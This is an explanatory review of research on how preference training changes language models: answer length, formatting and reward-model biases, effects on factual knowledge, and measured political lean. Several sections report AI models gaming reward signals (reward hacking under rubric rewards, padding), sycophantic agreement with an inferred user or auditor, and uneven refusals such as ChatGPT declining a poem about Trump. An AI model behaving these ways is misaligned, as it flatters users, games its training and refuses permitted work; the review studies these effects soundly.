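Two InstructGPT answers published by Ouyang and colleagues show that a longer or more detailed answer is not always more informative. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns, and ended with several possible outcomes. This long answer barely addresses the question, since the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several detailed theories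 that it had made up, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state.

There is strong evidence that preference training makes answers longer and reasonable evidence that it can bring out relevant detail, but much less evidence that it teaches a model new facts.

### How a slight preference for length becomes a habit

In its launch note for ChatGPT, OpenAI described the model as "often excessively verbose". OpenAI blamed trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and over-optimisation, which means pushing a model too far towards a high reward score.

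The rule that links a reward model's scores to raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With the logistic function written out, the chance that answer a beats answer b is

P(a beats b) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(r_a − r_b) ) )

where r_a and r_b are the two rewards. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l), where w is the answer the rater chose and l is the one the rater rejected. Solving the formula for the difference gives

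r_a − r_b = ln( P / (1 − P) )

Suppose that raters choose the longer of two otherwise similar answers 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward gap is then ln(0.6 / 0.4), which is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Under the reweighting formula for the best possible model, the odds of the longer answer become

π*(long) / π*(short) = [ π₀(long) / π₀(short) ] · exp( (r_long − r_short) / β )

With β at 0.1, the last factor is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. If the starting model gave the longer answer at odds of 1 to 9, the trained model gives it at odds of about 6.4 to 1. The longer answer's share rises from 10% to about 86%, even though raters chose the shorter answer 40% of the time.

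With the β of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used, the formula multiplies the odds by more than 600 million. Actual training stops long before that optimum, but the calculation shows how a mild preference among raters can become a nearly consistent behaviour in the model. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank all answers identically can still produce models that behave differently.

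Some of the extra length may come from what developers ask labellers to value. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions like the one about the pumpkin. Their instructions for the final evaluations warned against "overly long or rambling answers", but during training they asked labellers to put helpfulness first.

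### How much of the improvement is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the benefit of RLHF comes from longer answers. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models that already had supervised fine-tuning on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions, with upvotes as the preferences. RLCD contains better and worse answers, both written by a model that was prompted to produce each kind.

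| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the supervised model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the supervised model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

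To separate the effect of length from other changes, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the average reward within each band before and after training. If training had improved answers without lengthening them, the whole gain in reward would have appeared within the bands. Almost none of the gain on WebGPT did. The share was larger on Stack, perhaps partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so PPO had little room to extend them.

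They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

R(y) = 1 − | len(y) / L − 1 |

This reward is highest when the answer reaches a target length L, 156 tokens for WebGPT. It contains no information about content, yet models trained on it beat the supervised model about as often as models trained on human or synthetic preferences. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, so the apparent improvement might come only from that bias.

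Two further tests suggest that the model trained on length alone did not win simply because its answers were longer. That model won 56% of the time with an average of 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised WebGPT model gave a higher average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. When Singhal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. Their explanation is that repetitive padding is improbable under the starting model, so the penalty discourages it and pushes the model to lengthen its answers with description instead.

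If that is right, the experiment is good evidence for unlocking. A formula that counts tokens can't teach a model which details matter, so the useful details must have come from the supervised model. This fits with another result, in which Lin and colleagues used a prompt called URIAL to get detailed answers from base models without any training.

Singhal and colleagues traced the bias towards longer answers mainly to the reward models. When these models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Their predictions on most training pairs had low confidence, and the confident ones mostly favoured the longer answer, even when it was the wrong choice.

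Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones had mixed results. On WebGPT it removed the correlation but reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. On Stack the trained model's answers fell to 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. So preference training doesn't have to lengthen answers, but it tends to when length is the easiest pattern to find in the preferences.

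### Length and formatting bias in newer models

These results come from small models and rather noisy preference data, but length inflation has continued. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each answer with others sampled for the same prompt. The average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the reward took length into account, the average stayed almost the same, at 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Much of the improvement in quality therefore did not depend on longer answers.

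Scoring answers against a checklist, or rubric, can create the same pressure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with meeting criteria that required something to be absent. A longer answer also makes more claims that could be wrong. These results are correlational, and the researchers do not claim that the rubrics caused the growth.

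Reward models favour other surface features too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists bullet points, jargon and agreement with the user, and suggests that models learn to treat these as signs of quality because they often occur in preferred answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds the number of paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". Preference training can therefore make an answer look more organised and thorough without adding relevant detail.

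Attempts to correct for length can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded correct answer, with average lengths of 184, 171 and 477 words. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether it was concise or padded, but none of the five did. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but often chose correctly when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to discourage verbosity, had the opposite bias and were less accurate when the correct answer was padded.

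Fein and colleagues reduced both biases by finding the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates long correct answers from short ones, then removing the activity along that direction. This did not reduce accuracy on the concise answers. The method works best when a bias varies along a single direction, as length mostly does. It had limited success with the tendency to reward agreement with the user.

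Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. Its score on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. They explain that several superficial features raise the reward together, and a model that can no longer gain from one will use the others more.

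They also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction removed a bias or shifted it. Finding out requires training a model on the corrected reward and checking its own answers for several biases at once. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind.

Newer methods try to keep length from outweighing quality. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), quality alone decides whether training reinforces or suppresses an answer, and a shorter answer gets a bonus only if its quality already earned reinforcement. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests this kind of correction on pairs of real responses in which people preferred the shorter one, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

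### Whether longer answers contain new knowledge

Preference data is a poor source of facts. A ranking of nine answers holds about 18 bits of information, because there are 362,880 possible orders. Even if labellers had ranked nine answers every time, the 33,000 rankings used for InstructGPT would come to less than 100 kilobytes. The reward model can pass on more than this, since it is a pretrained language model and may give higher scores to true statements that no labeller checked. But Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train all their models, including the largest, which had 175 billion parameters. The smaller network is unlikely to hold many facts that the larger one lacks.

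InstructGPT nevertheless became much more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues used models trained for the task to judge whether each answer was true and whether it was also informative. The table gives the results for the largest models when the prompt included six sample questions and answers.

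| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| After PPO | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| After PPO with some pretraining text mixed in | 71.2% | 68.9% |

These figures show the effect of each training stage separately, which comparisons of released models can't. Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost half of those answers were uninformative. Preference training produced nearly all of the increase in answers that were both true and informative. Human evaluators found a smaller improvement, with InstructGPT giving such answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

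The gain may come from knowledge the base model already had. Web pages contain both popular myths and corrections of them, so a base model may have learned the right answer and still continue a question with the myth. Preference training can then make the correct answer more likely without teaching the model anything about coughing or heart attacks. This explanation is more plausible given the evidence from Du and colleagues that base models already distinguish true from false statements internally.

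The results also changed when Ouyang and colleagues left out the sample questions and told the PPO model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Its answers were then true 87.9% of the time, but both true and informative only 38.2% of the time. The weights were the same under both prompts, so an uninformative answer does not always mean that the model lacks the relevant fact.

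InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures cover only tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the text in the prompt. The improvement is valuable, but it has even less to do with stored knowledge, because a model can get better at keeping to its source without knowing any more about the subject.

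Multiple-choice exams provide a more direct test because they give no credit for length or style, the main features that could make a tuned model look more knowledgeable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's capability, although it had made its confidence less well calibrated.

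Scores on some individual exams changed more than the average, in both directions. The score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the SAT writing score fell from 90.9% to 84.1%. Some of this may be noise, since even the largest rise in the published extract of the results, from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad paper, would be only seven more correct answers out of 60. OpenAI did not compare free-response answers because its method probably favoured the model that followed instructions better. The result therefore supports the view that RLHF added little knowledge overall, but it does not show how many correct facts each version would include in an ordinary answer.

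Tuning can even make facts harder to obtain. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to list facts from a model's memory, such as the area of a lake or the city where someone died. The best system used the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, prompted with unfinished sentences instead of questions. It scored 0.684 out of 1, compared with 0.568 for the tuned version in its chat format, and did better on all six types of fact.

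Part of that gap might have come from the different prompts, so Khalil and Mourad gave both versions the same unfinished sentences about the areas of 100 places. The base model's most frequent answer was correct for 88% of the places and the tuned model's for 58%. In eight to twelve attempts, the base model gave the correct figure at least once for 95% of places, but the tuned model did so for only 69%. Khalil and Mourad read this as a sign that tuning had removed facts from the model. A dozen attempts can't establish that, because tuning often narrows the range of answers a model gives, so a rare correct answer may not appear. The loss was also much smaller in two other model families, at 8 percentage points each for Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo. It seems to depend on how a developer tunes the model, and these comparisons don't show which stage of tuning is responsible.

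InstructGPT also became worse at reading comprehension and translation, even though people preferred its answers. On SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about short passages, GPT-3 scored 64.3, while the PPO model scored 43.7. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning brought the score back up to 59.9. In the smallest model, even a KL penalty 100 times the usual strength didn't repair such losses.

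### What happens when fine-tuning introduces new facts

Supervised fine-tuning is more likely than preference training to teach a model new facts, because its example answers can state them directly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model learns such facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions about people, places and organisations. To check whether the model already knew a fact, they asked it each question with ten different sets of solved examples and collected 17 answers per set. They counted the fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct.

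They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts, keeping the total number of examples constant. The model learned the unknown facts far more slowly. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it did best on new test questions, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. With 50 passes it learned them all, but its accuracy on other questions fell. Gekhman and colleagues fitted the relationship with a simple equation:

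accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

Accuracy is in per cent. K is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. Learning an unknown example lowers accuracy about as much as learning a known one raises it. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy.

Gekhman and colleagues trained one version of the model only on facts it didn't know, then tested it on questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly. It answered 95.6% correctly when they stopped training early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy also fell on types of fact missing from the training data, so examples about where places are could make the model less accurate about who founded a company. Long training alone doesn't explain the drop, because accuracy hardly fell when they removed the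 unknown examples and trained for just as long. They suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

Fine-tuning helped the model use facts it already had. The best training examples were facts that the base model's most probable answer got right with some prompts but not others. Training on these instead of facts the model always got right raised accuracy on other facts of this kind from 60.1% to 69.9%. A tuned model can therefore include more correct facts in its answers without learning new ones. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning does more than set style and format, even if most of the knowledge comes from pretraining.

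They studied only one model, but later work supports their main finding. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts held out of the training data peaked at 93% within the first two passes. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts, levelling off once it had learned them. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy remained stable. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that may explain the drop: names that a model has just learned as answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

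Gekhman and colleagues used answers of a few words, whereas a chatbot may make dozens of claims in one reply. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) extended the test to long answers in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the example answers in a public set of conversations into separate claims. For each claim that required factual knowledge, they asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, five questions, and they removed the claims it could not recall consistently. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the original answers and another on the edited ones, and asked both for biographies of 500 people.

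Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the checkable claims from the model tuned on the original answers and 56.2% of those from the model tuned on the edited answers. But the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, mainly because the second model declined to write about 252 of the people. Each model averaged about ten supported claims per biography it wrote. The second model was therefore more reliable but gave no more correct detail per answer, and it probably wrote about an easier set of people. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and describe the result as a more cautious policy about when to answer.

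Alibaba's own tuned version of the model did better on both measures. It made 6,100 supported claims, or about 24 per biography written, and 60.5% of its claims were supported, although it also declined to write about 243 people. Alibaba had used a much larger post-training process, so the comparison can't show whether the additional facts came from preference training, other tuning, or better use of information the model had already learned.

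### How much data it takes to add knowledge

Later training can still add knowledge, even if the model learns it slowly. On a small scale, Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B a hundred news events. Larger experiments have taught models much more by generating many versions of the same source material, so that they encounter each fact in many wordings.

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) describes a two-stage method for generating this kind of text. The method raised factual recall by 160% to 312% relative to the starting level on specialist and deliberately difficult questions, and recall kept improving as the synthetic data grew to 4 billion words. The researchers also generated a trillion tokens of synthetic text based on Wikipedia to train a model called Meta WikiExpert. At that scale, the method is closer to pretraining than to tuning a chat model.

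*SPA* (2026) shows that the amount of synthetic text affects how accurately a model answers questions about the source passages. With five synthetic texts per passage, a model reached 58.2% accuracy, which the researchers considered too low. Accuracy improved when they generated more, and they tried as many as 3,200 texts per passage. In another test, they used 455 million tokens, about 350 times the length of the original documents.

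These results show that a model can gain knowledge after pretraining, but they don't suggest that ordinary chat tuning adds much. The source documents in that last test contained only about 1.3 million tokens. InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations, with answers limited to 1,000 tokens, came to at most 13 million tokens, spread over every subject OpenAI's customers had asked about. Few facts could have appeared there in more than one or two wordings.

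## Balanced answers on political and contested questions

Impartiality was one of the four habits that Fu and colleagues credited to RLHF. The word covers at least three properties, and a chatbot can have one without the others. It may present several sides of a question, decline to say which side is right, or show no measurable lean towards one political camp across many questions.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The chatbot replies that economists disagree, then explains, with figures, that a higher minimum raises the pay of poor families and reduces staff turnover. It adds that some business owners worry about costs, and ends by saying that the choice depends on the user's values. The answer presents two sides without picking one, but it supports one side with evidence and reduces the other to a complaint from people with money at stake.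 If the chatbot handles taxes, rents and trade unions in the same way, it leans left, even though every answer has a balanced format.

A single answer can't show that a model leans to one side, because the evidence on that question may favour that side. Researchers therefore ask many questions and have to decide which are open to reasonable disagreement.

Refusals can be uneven too. Brookings' *The politics of AI* confirmed in April 2023 that ChatGPT would write a poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. By early May, ChatGPT wrote one about Trump as well. A few weeks is too short for a new round of pretraining, so unless the change was due to chance, it probably came from tuning, a system prompt or a filter.

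### How tuning produces the balanced format

Pretraining data includes manifestos, opinion columns, forum arguments and encyclopaedia articles, and a base model can continue any of them. It will most likely continue "The minimum wage kills jobs because" with more of the same argument, but a survey of opinions is more likely if the prompt looks like the start of an encyclopaedia entry. So a base model can write a balanced answer, but it may just as easily write a partisan one when given a political question with no other context.

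Fine-tuning on example answers can make a model give balanced answers by default. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, on 14,293 passages that try to reconcile left and right. Some passages came from a think tank and a book, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote others based on the same principles. The fine-tuned model scored closer to the centre on political tests, without further preference training.

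The people or models that judge answers follow written instructions on what counts as balanced. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes both written instructions for an AI grader that penalises political bias and reference answers that illustrate the company's standard of objectivity. OpenAI developed the evaluation for training its models as well as testing them.

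*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that since early 2024 Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward its Claude models for responses that match a list of written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. Anthropic also asks for even-handedness in Claude's system prompt, and says that doing so can make a substantial difference. Some of the balance users see therefore depends on the prompt as well as the weights.

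Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers, and more users trusted answers from models prompted to be neutral. If raters also prefer neutral answers, preference training will favour balanced answers even without instructions about politics.

Preference training can make two-sided answers common without teaching the model any new arguments, but it does not necessarily make the two sides equally well argued. If the model produces stronger arguments for one side and raters check only that both sides appear, its two-sided answers can still favour that side.

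In *Digital Pantheon* (2026), researchers tuned Google's Gemma 3 27B to speak for political parties in simulated coalition talks. The paper explains that supervised fine-tuning changes the model's style, but that under hostile prompting the model returns to an "ingrained prior for encyclopedic neutrality". The researchers therefore added direct preference optimisation (DPO). If so, training on examples alone may not make a model handle politics consistently, which would also give developers who want balanced answers a reason to reward balance as well as demonstrate it.

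### What tests of current chatbots measure

OpenAI's evaluation from October 2025 covers 100 topics with about 500 questions. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. A version of GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as its own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

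OpenAI reported worst-case bias scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and about 30% less bias in the GPT-5 models. Charged liberal questions reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias, but this partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The total score combines faults in format and substance and doesn't show which way a model leans, so a low score doesn't quite mean that the model has no lean.

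Anthropic's evaluation, published a month later, compares answers to opposite requests. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as requests to argue for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy, across 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

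Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model tested, but did so in only 46% of responses. This is compatible with its high score because the test measures whether users on both sides get equal help, and a model can write two one-sided essays of equal quality. A model could score 100% and still choose the left-wing policy whenever someone asked it to choose.

The ranking also depends on the set-up. Anthropic ran the Claude, Grok and Llama models with their system prompts, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. When GPT-5 was the grader, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the prompt asked.

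Both developers were testing their own products at a time when the results had commercial value. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that President Trump had ordered that chatbots from companies doing business with the government be free of political bias.

Independent tests in 2026 at first gave less favourable results. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested several models for the *Washington Post* with questions by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. He asked for answers of no more than 30 words and marked whether each contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's model gave both sides in more than 90%. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave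 only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but gave left-leaning ones more often.

It is hard to fit two arguments into thirty words. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, removed the restrictions one at a time. The table gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

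| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the *Post*'s system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The weights were the same in every row, so the drop shows how much the balanced format depends on the prompt.

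The replication then graded the remaining answers more strictly. GPT-5.5 presented both sides in 81.1% of them, but 72.6% showed some preference for the left, so at least 53.7% must have presented both sides and still favoured the left. Most of this lean was mild, and only 10.5% of answers took a solidly left position overall. Of Claude Opus 4.8's answers, 29.5% showed some preference for the left, and all of those gave the right-leaning arguments real consideration. The judges were two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, whose own lean could affect what they count as neutral.

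The task also matters. Before Sweden's election in September 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models in Swedish on writing tasks such as essays and short blog posts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports the results for just over 148,000 texts, covering 107 issues and 77 writing tasks. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral on the issue, then compared it with the parties' positions. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party. OpenAI's model stood out for writing mostly neutral and balanced texts, although GPT-5.5 had been the most one-sided model in the *Post*'s test. Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. The middle in Sweden may still be left of centre in the United States, so the study doesn't contradict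 the American findings on political lean.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play over several turns to score models' political values from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.81, not significantly different from zero. A mild left lean by American standards therefore appears in several kinds of test, even in models that usually present both sides.

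### Whose opinions models matched before and after tuning

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine early models with the American public. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using the score

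A = average over questions of [ 1 − WD(D₁, D₂) / (N − 1) ]

D₁ and D₂ are the two distributions of answers, and N is the number of options. WD, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, where each amount moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the options. Suppose a group splits evenly between the first two of four options and a model always chooses the first. Half the probability has to move one step, so WD is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83.

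The table gives the scores for GPT-3 (davinci) and three of OpenAI's tuned models.

| Survey group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

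GPT-3 matched moderates best and was almost equally close to liberals and conservatives. The difference in how closely each model matched those two groups was 0.001 for GPT-3, 0.019 for text-davinci-002 and 0.038 for text-davinci-003. Only text-davinci-003 had RLHF, so about half the gap appeared without reinforcement learning. The models didn't all share one base model, so the differences between them don't show the effect of any single training stage.

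The tuned models matched every group less well than GPT-3 did. Text-davinci-003 often gave more than 99% of its probability to one option, whereas people in any group disagree. Its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as close to a caricature of liberal opinion, but on religion it was closer to conservatives. It refused to answer only 1–2% of the time, although developers encourage tuned models not to take a stance on contentious issues. Multiple-choice questions don't allow a two-sided answer, so they can reveal a lean that doesn't show in the usual format.

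Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's tuned models best matched groups that resembled the contractors who had trained InstructGPT, many of whom were young and had college degrees. They don't claim that the contractors caused the shift, because OpenAI hasn't published the data for its commercial models. A tuned model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs behaved much like the base models, so human feedback doesn't always move a model this far.

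Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and five base models around the end of 2023. On the Political Compass Test, whose axes run from −10 to 10, the chat models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one, making them left-wing and libertarian on average. The base models scored close to the centre, so the lean seemed to appear during post-training.

Rozado also shifted the political lean of GPT-3.5 Turbo with relatively little text. He trained one copy on 7.6 million tokens of left-leaning text and another on 6.8 million tokens of right-leaning text, and each moved in the intended direction. Supervised tuning can therefore set a lean, but the experiment doesn't show that it set the lean of the commercial models. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed scores whether or not the training text was political,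 so a change in score after tuning is weak evidence about the politics of the tuning data.

### Why questionnaire scores are hard to compare

The base models Rozado tested gave no usable answer 42% of the time, compared with 11% for chat models. When software did match a base model's response to one of the test's options, Rozado agreed with the match only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for chat models. He calls the base-model results inconclusive, since random answers to the same tests also produce scores near the centre.

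Random answers pull any score towards the middle. If a fraction q of a model's answers is random, and its other answers average t on a scale centred on zero, the expected score is

s = (1 − q) · t

If three-quarters of a model's answers are random and average zero, and the rest average −4, its overall score will be only −1. Tuning that only taught it to answer coherently would move the score to −4, and the model would seem to have become more left-wing. Asking more questions reduces chance variation but doesn't stop random answers from pulling the score towards zero. Comparing the direction of base and tuned models' scores can therefore be informative, but comparing their size is unreliable.

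Santurkar and colleagues read the model's answer probabilities, which avoids unusable text but doesn't solve the whole problem. A base model that spreads its probability across the options because it failed to process the question will still score fairly well with every group.

Tuned models are unstable in a different way, in that their answers shift with the asker's stated politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 500 survey questions that divide the American parties, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of items. When the prompt began with "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%.

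In a follow-up test, the models predicted 75% of the time that the person asking an unmarked question wanted the Democratic answer. When asked to describe that person, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual left-leaning score partly reflects agreement with an imagined researcher. They also note that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because each model's starting score is used to calculate how far it moved. The main result is still hard to reconcile with a fixed political position.

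Törnberg and Schimmel think it plausible that preference training strengthens models' agreement with the user. If so, some of the apparent leftward shift after tuning may be a change in how models adapt to the person asking. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that instruction wording, language and answer format all significantly affected scores for eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, although most models' average scores were still left-wing and libertarian.

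### Tracing the lean to training data and reward models

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3.

| Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
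| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The pretraining data of two other models, Falcon 2 and Pythia, had ratios of 2.27 and 2.55. Post-training data contains a smaller share of political text, but that text is much more lopsided.

Ceron and colleagues also asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from European voting guides, sampling 2,160 answers to each across different wordings and prompts. They grouped the answers into eight policy areas, such as welfare and migration, and compared them with the positions in the training documents. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the tuned versions in each area, though less consistently. The base model's positions correlated with those in its pretraining data at 0.92. The correlation with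 tuning data was 0.96 for the supervised model and 0.93 for the DPO model.

This comparison of direction is less vulnerable to random answers than Rozado's comparison of scores, and it suggests that the lean begins before post-training. The correlations can't show which data the model learned the lean from. The pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model that matches one will match the others too. Each correlation also uses only eight points. OLMo 3's base model had been trained on instruction data in midtraining, and for Pythia, an older base model, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues say that their results don't establish causation.

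*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared models with their training data on issues from US Supreme Court cases. It found no significant correlation with the post-training data, but Ceron and colleagues cite it as showing a strong correlation with training data more generally. This also points towards pretraining, although all the models it studied had already been post-trained.

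Preference training could add to the lean through the reward model. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The gap was wider for larger models, although the models also differed in their training data.

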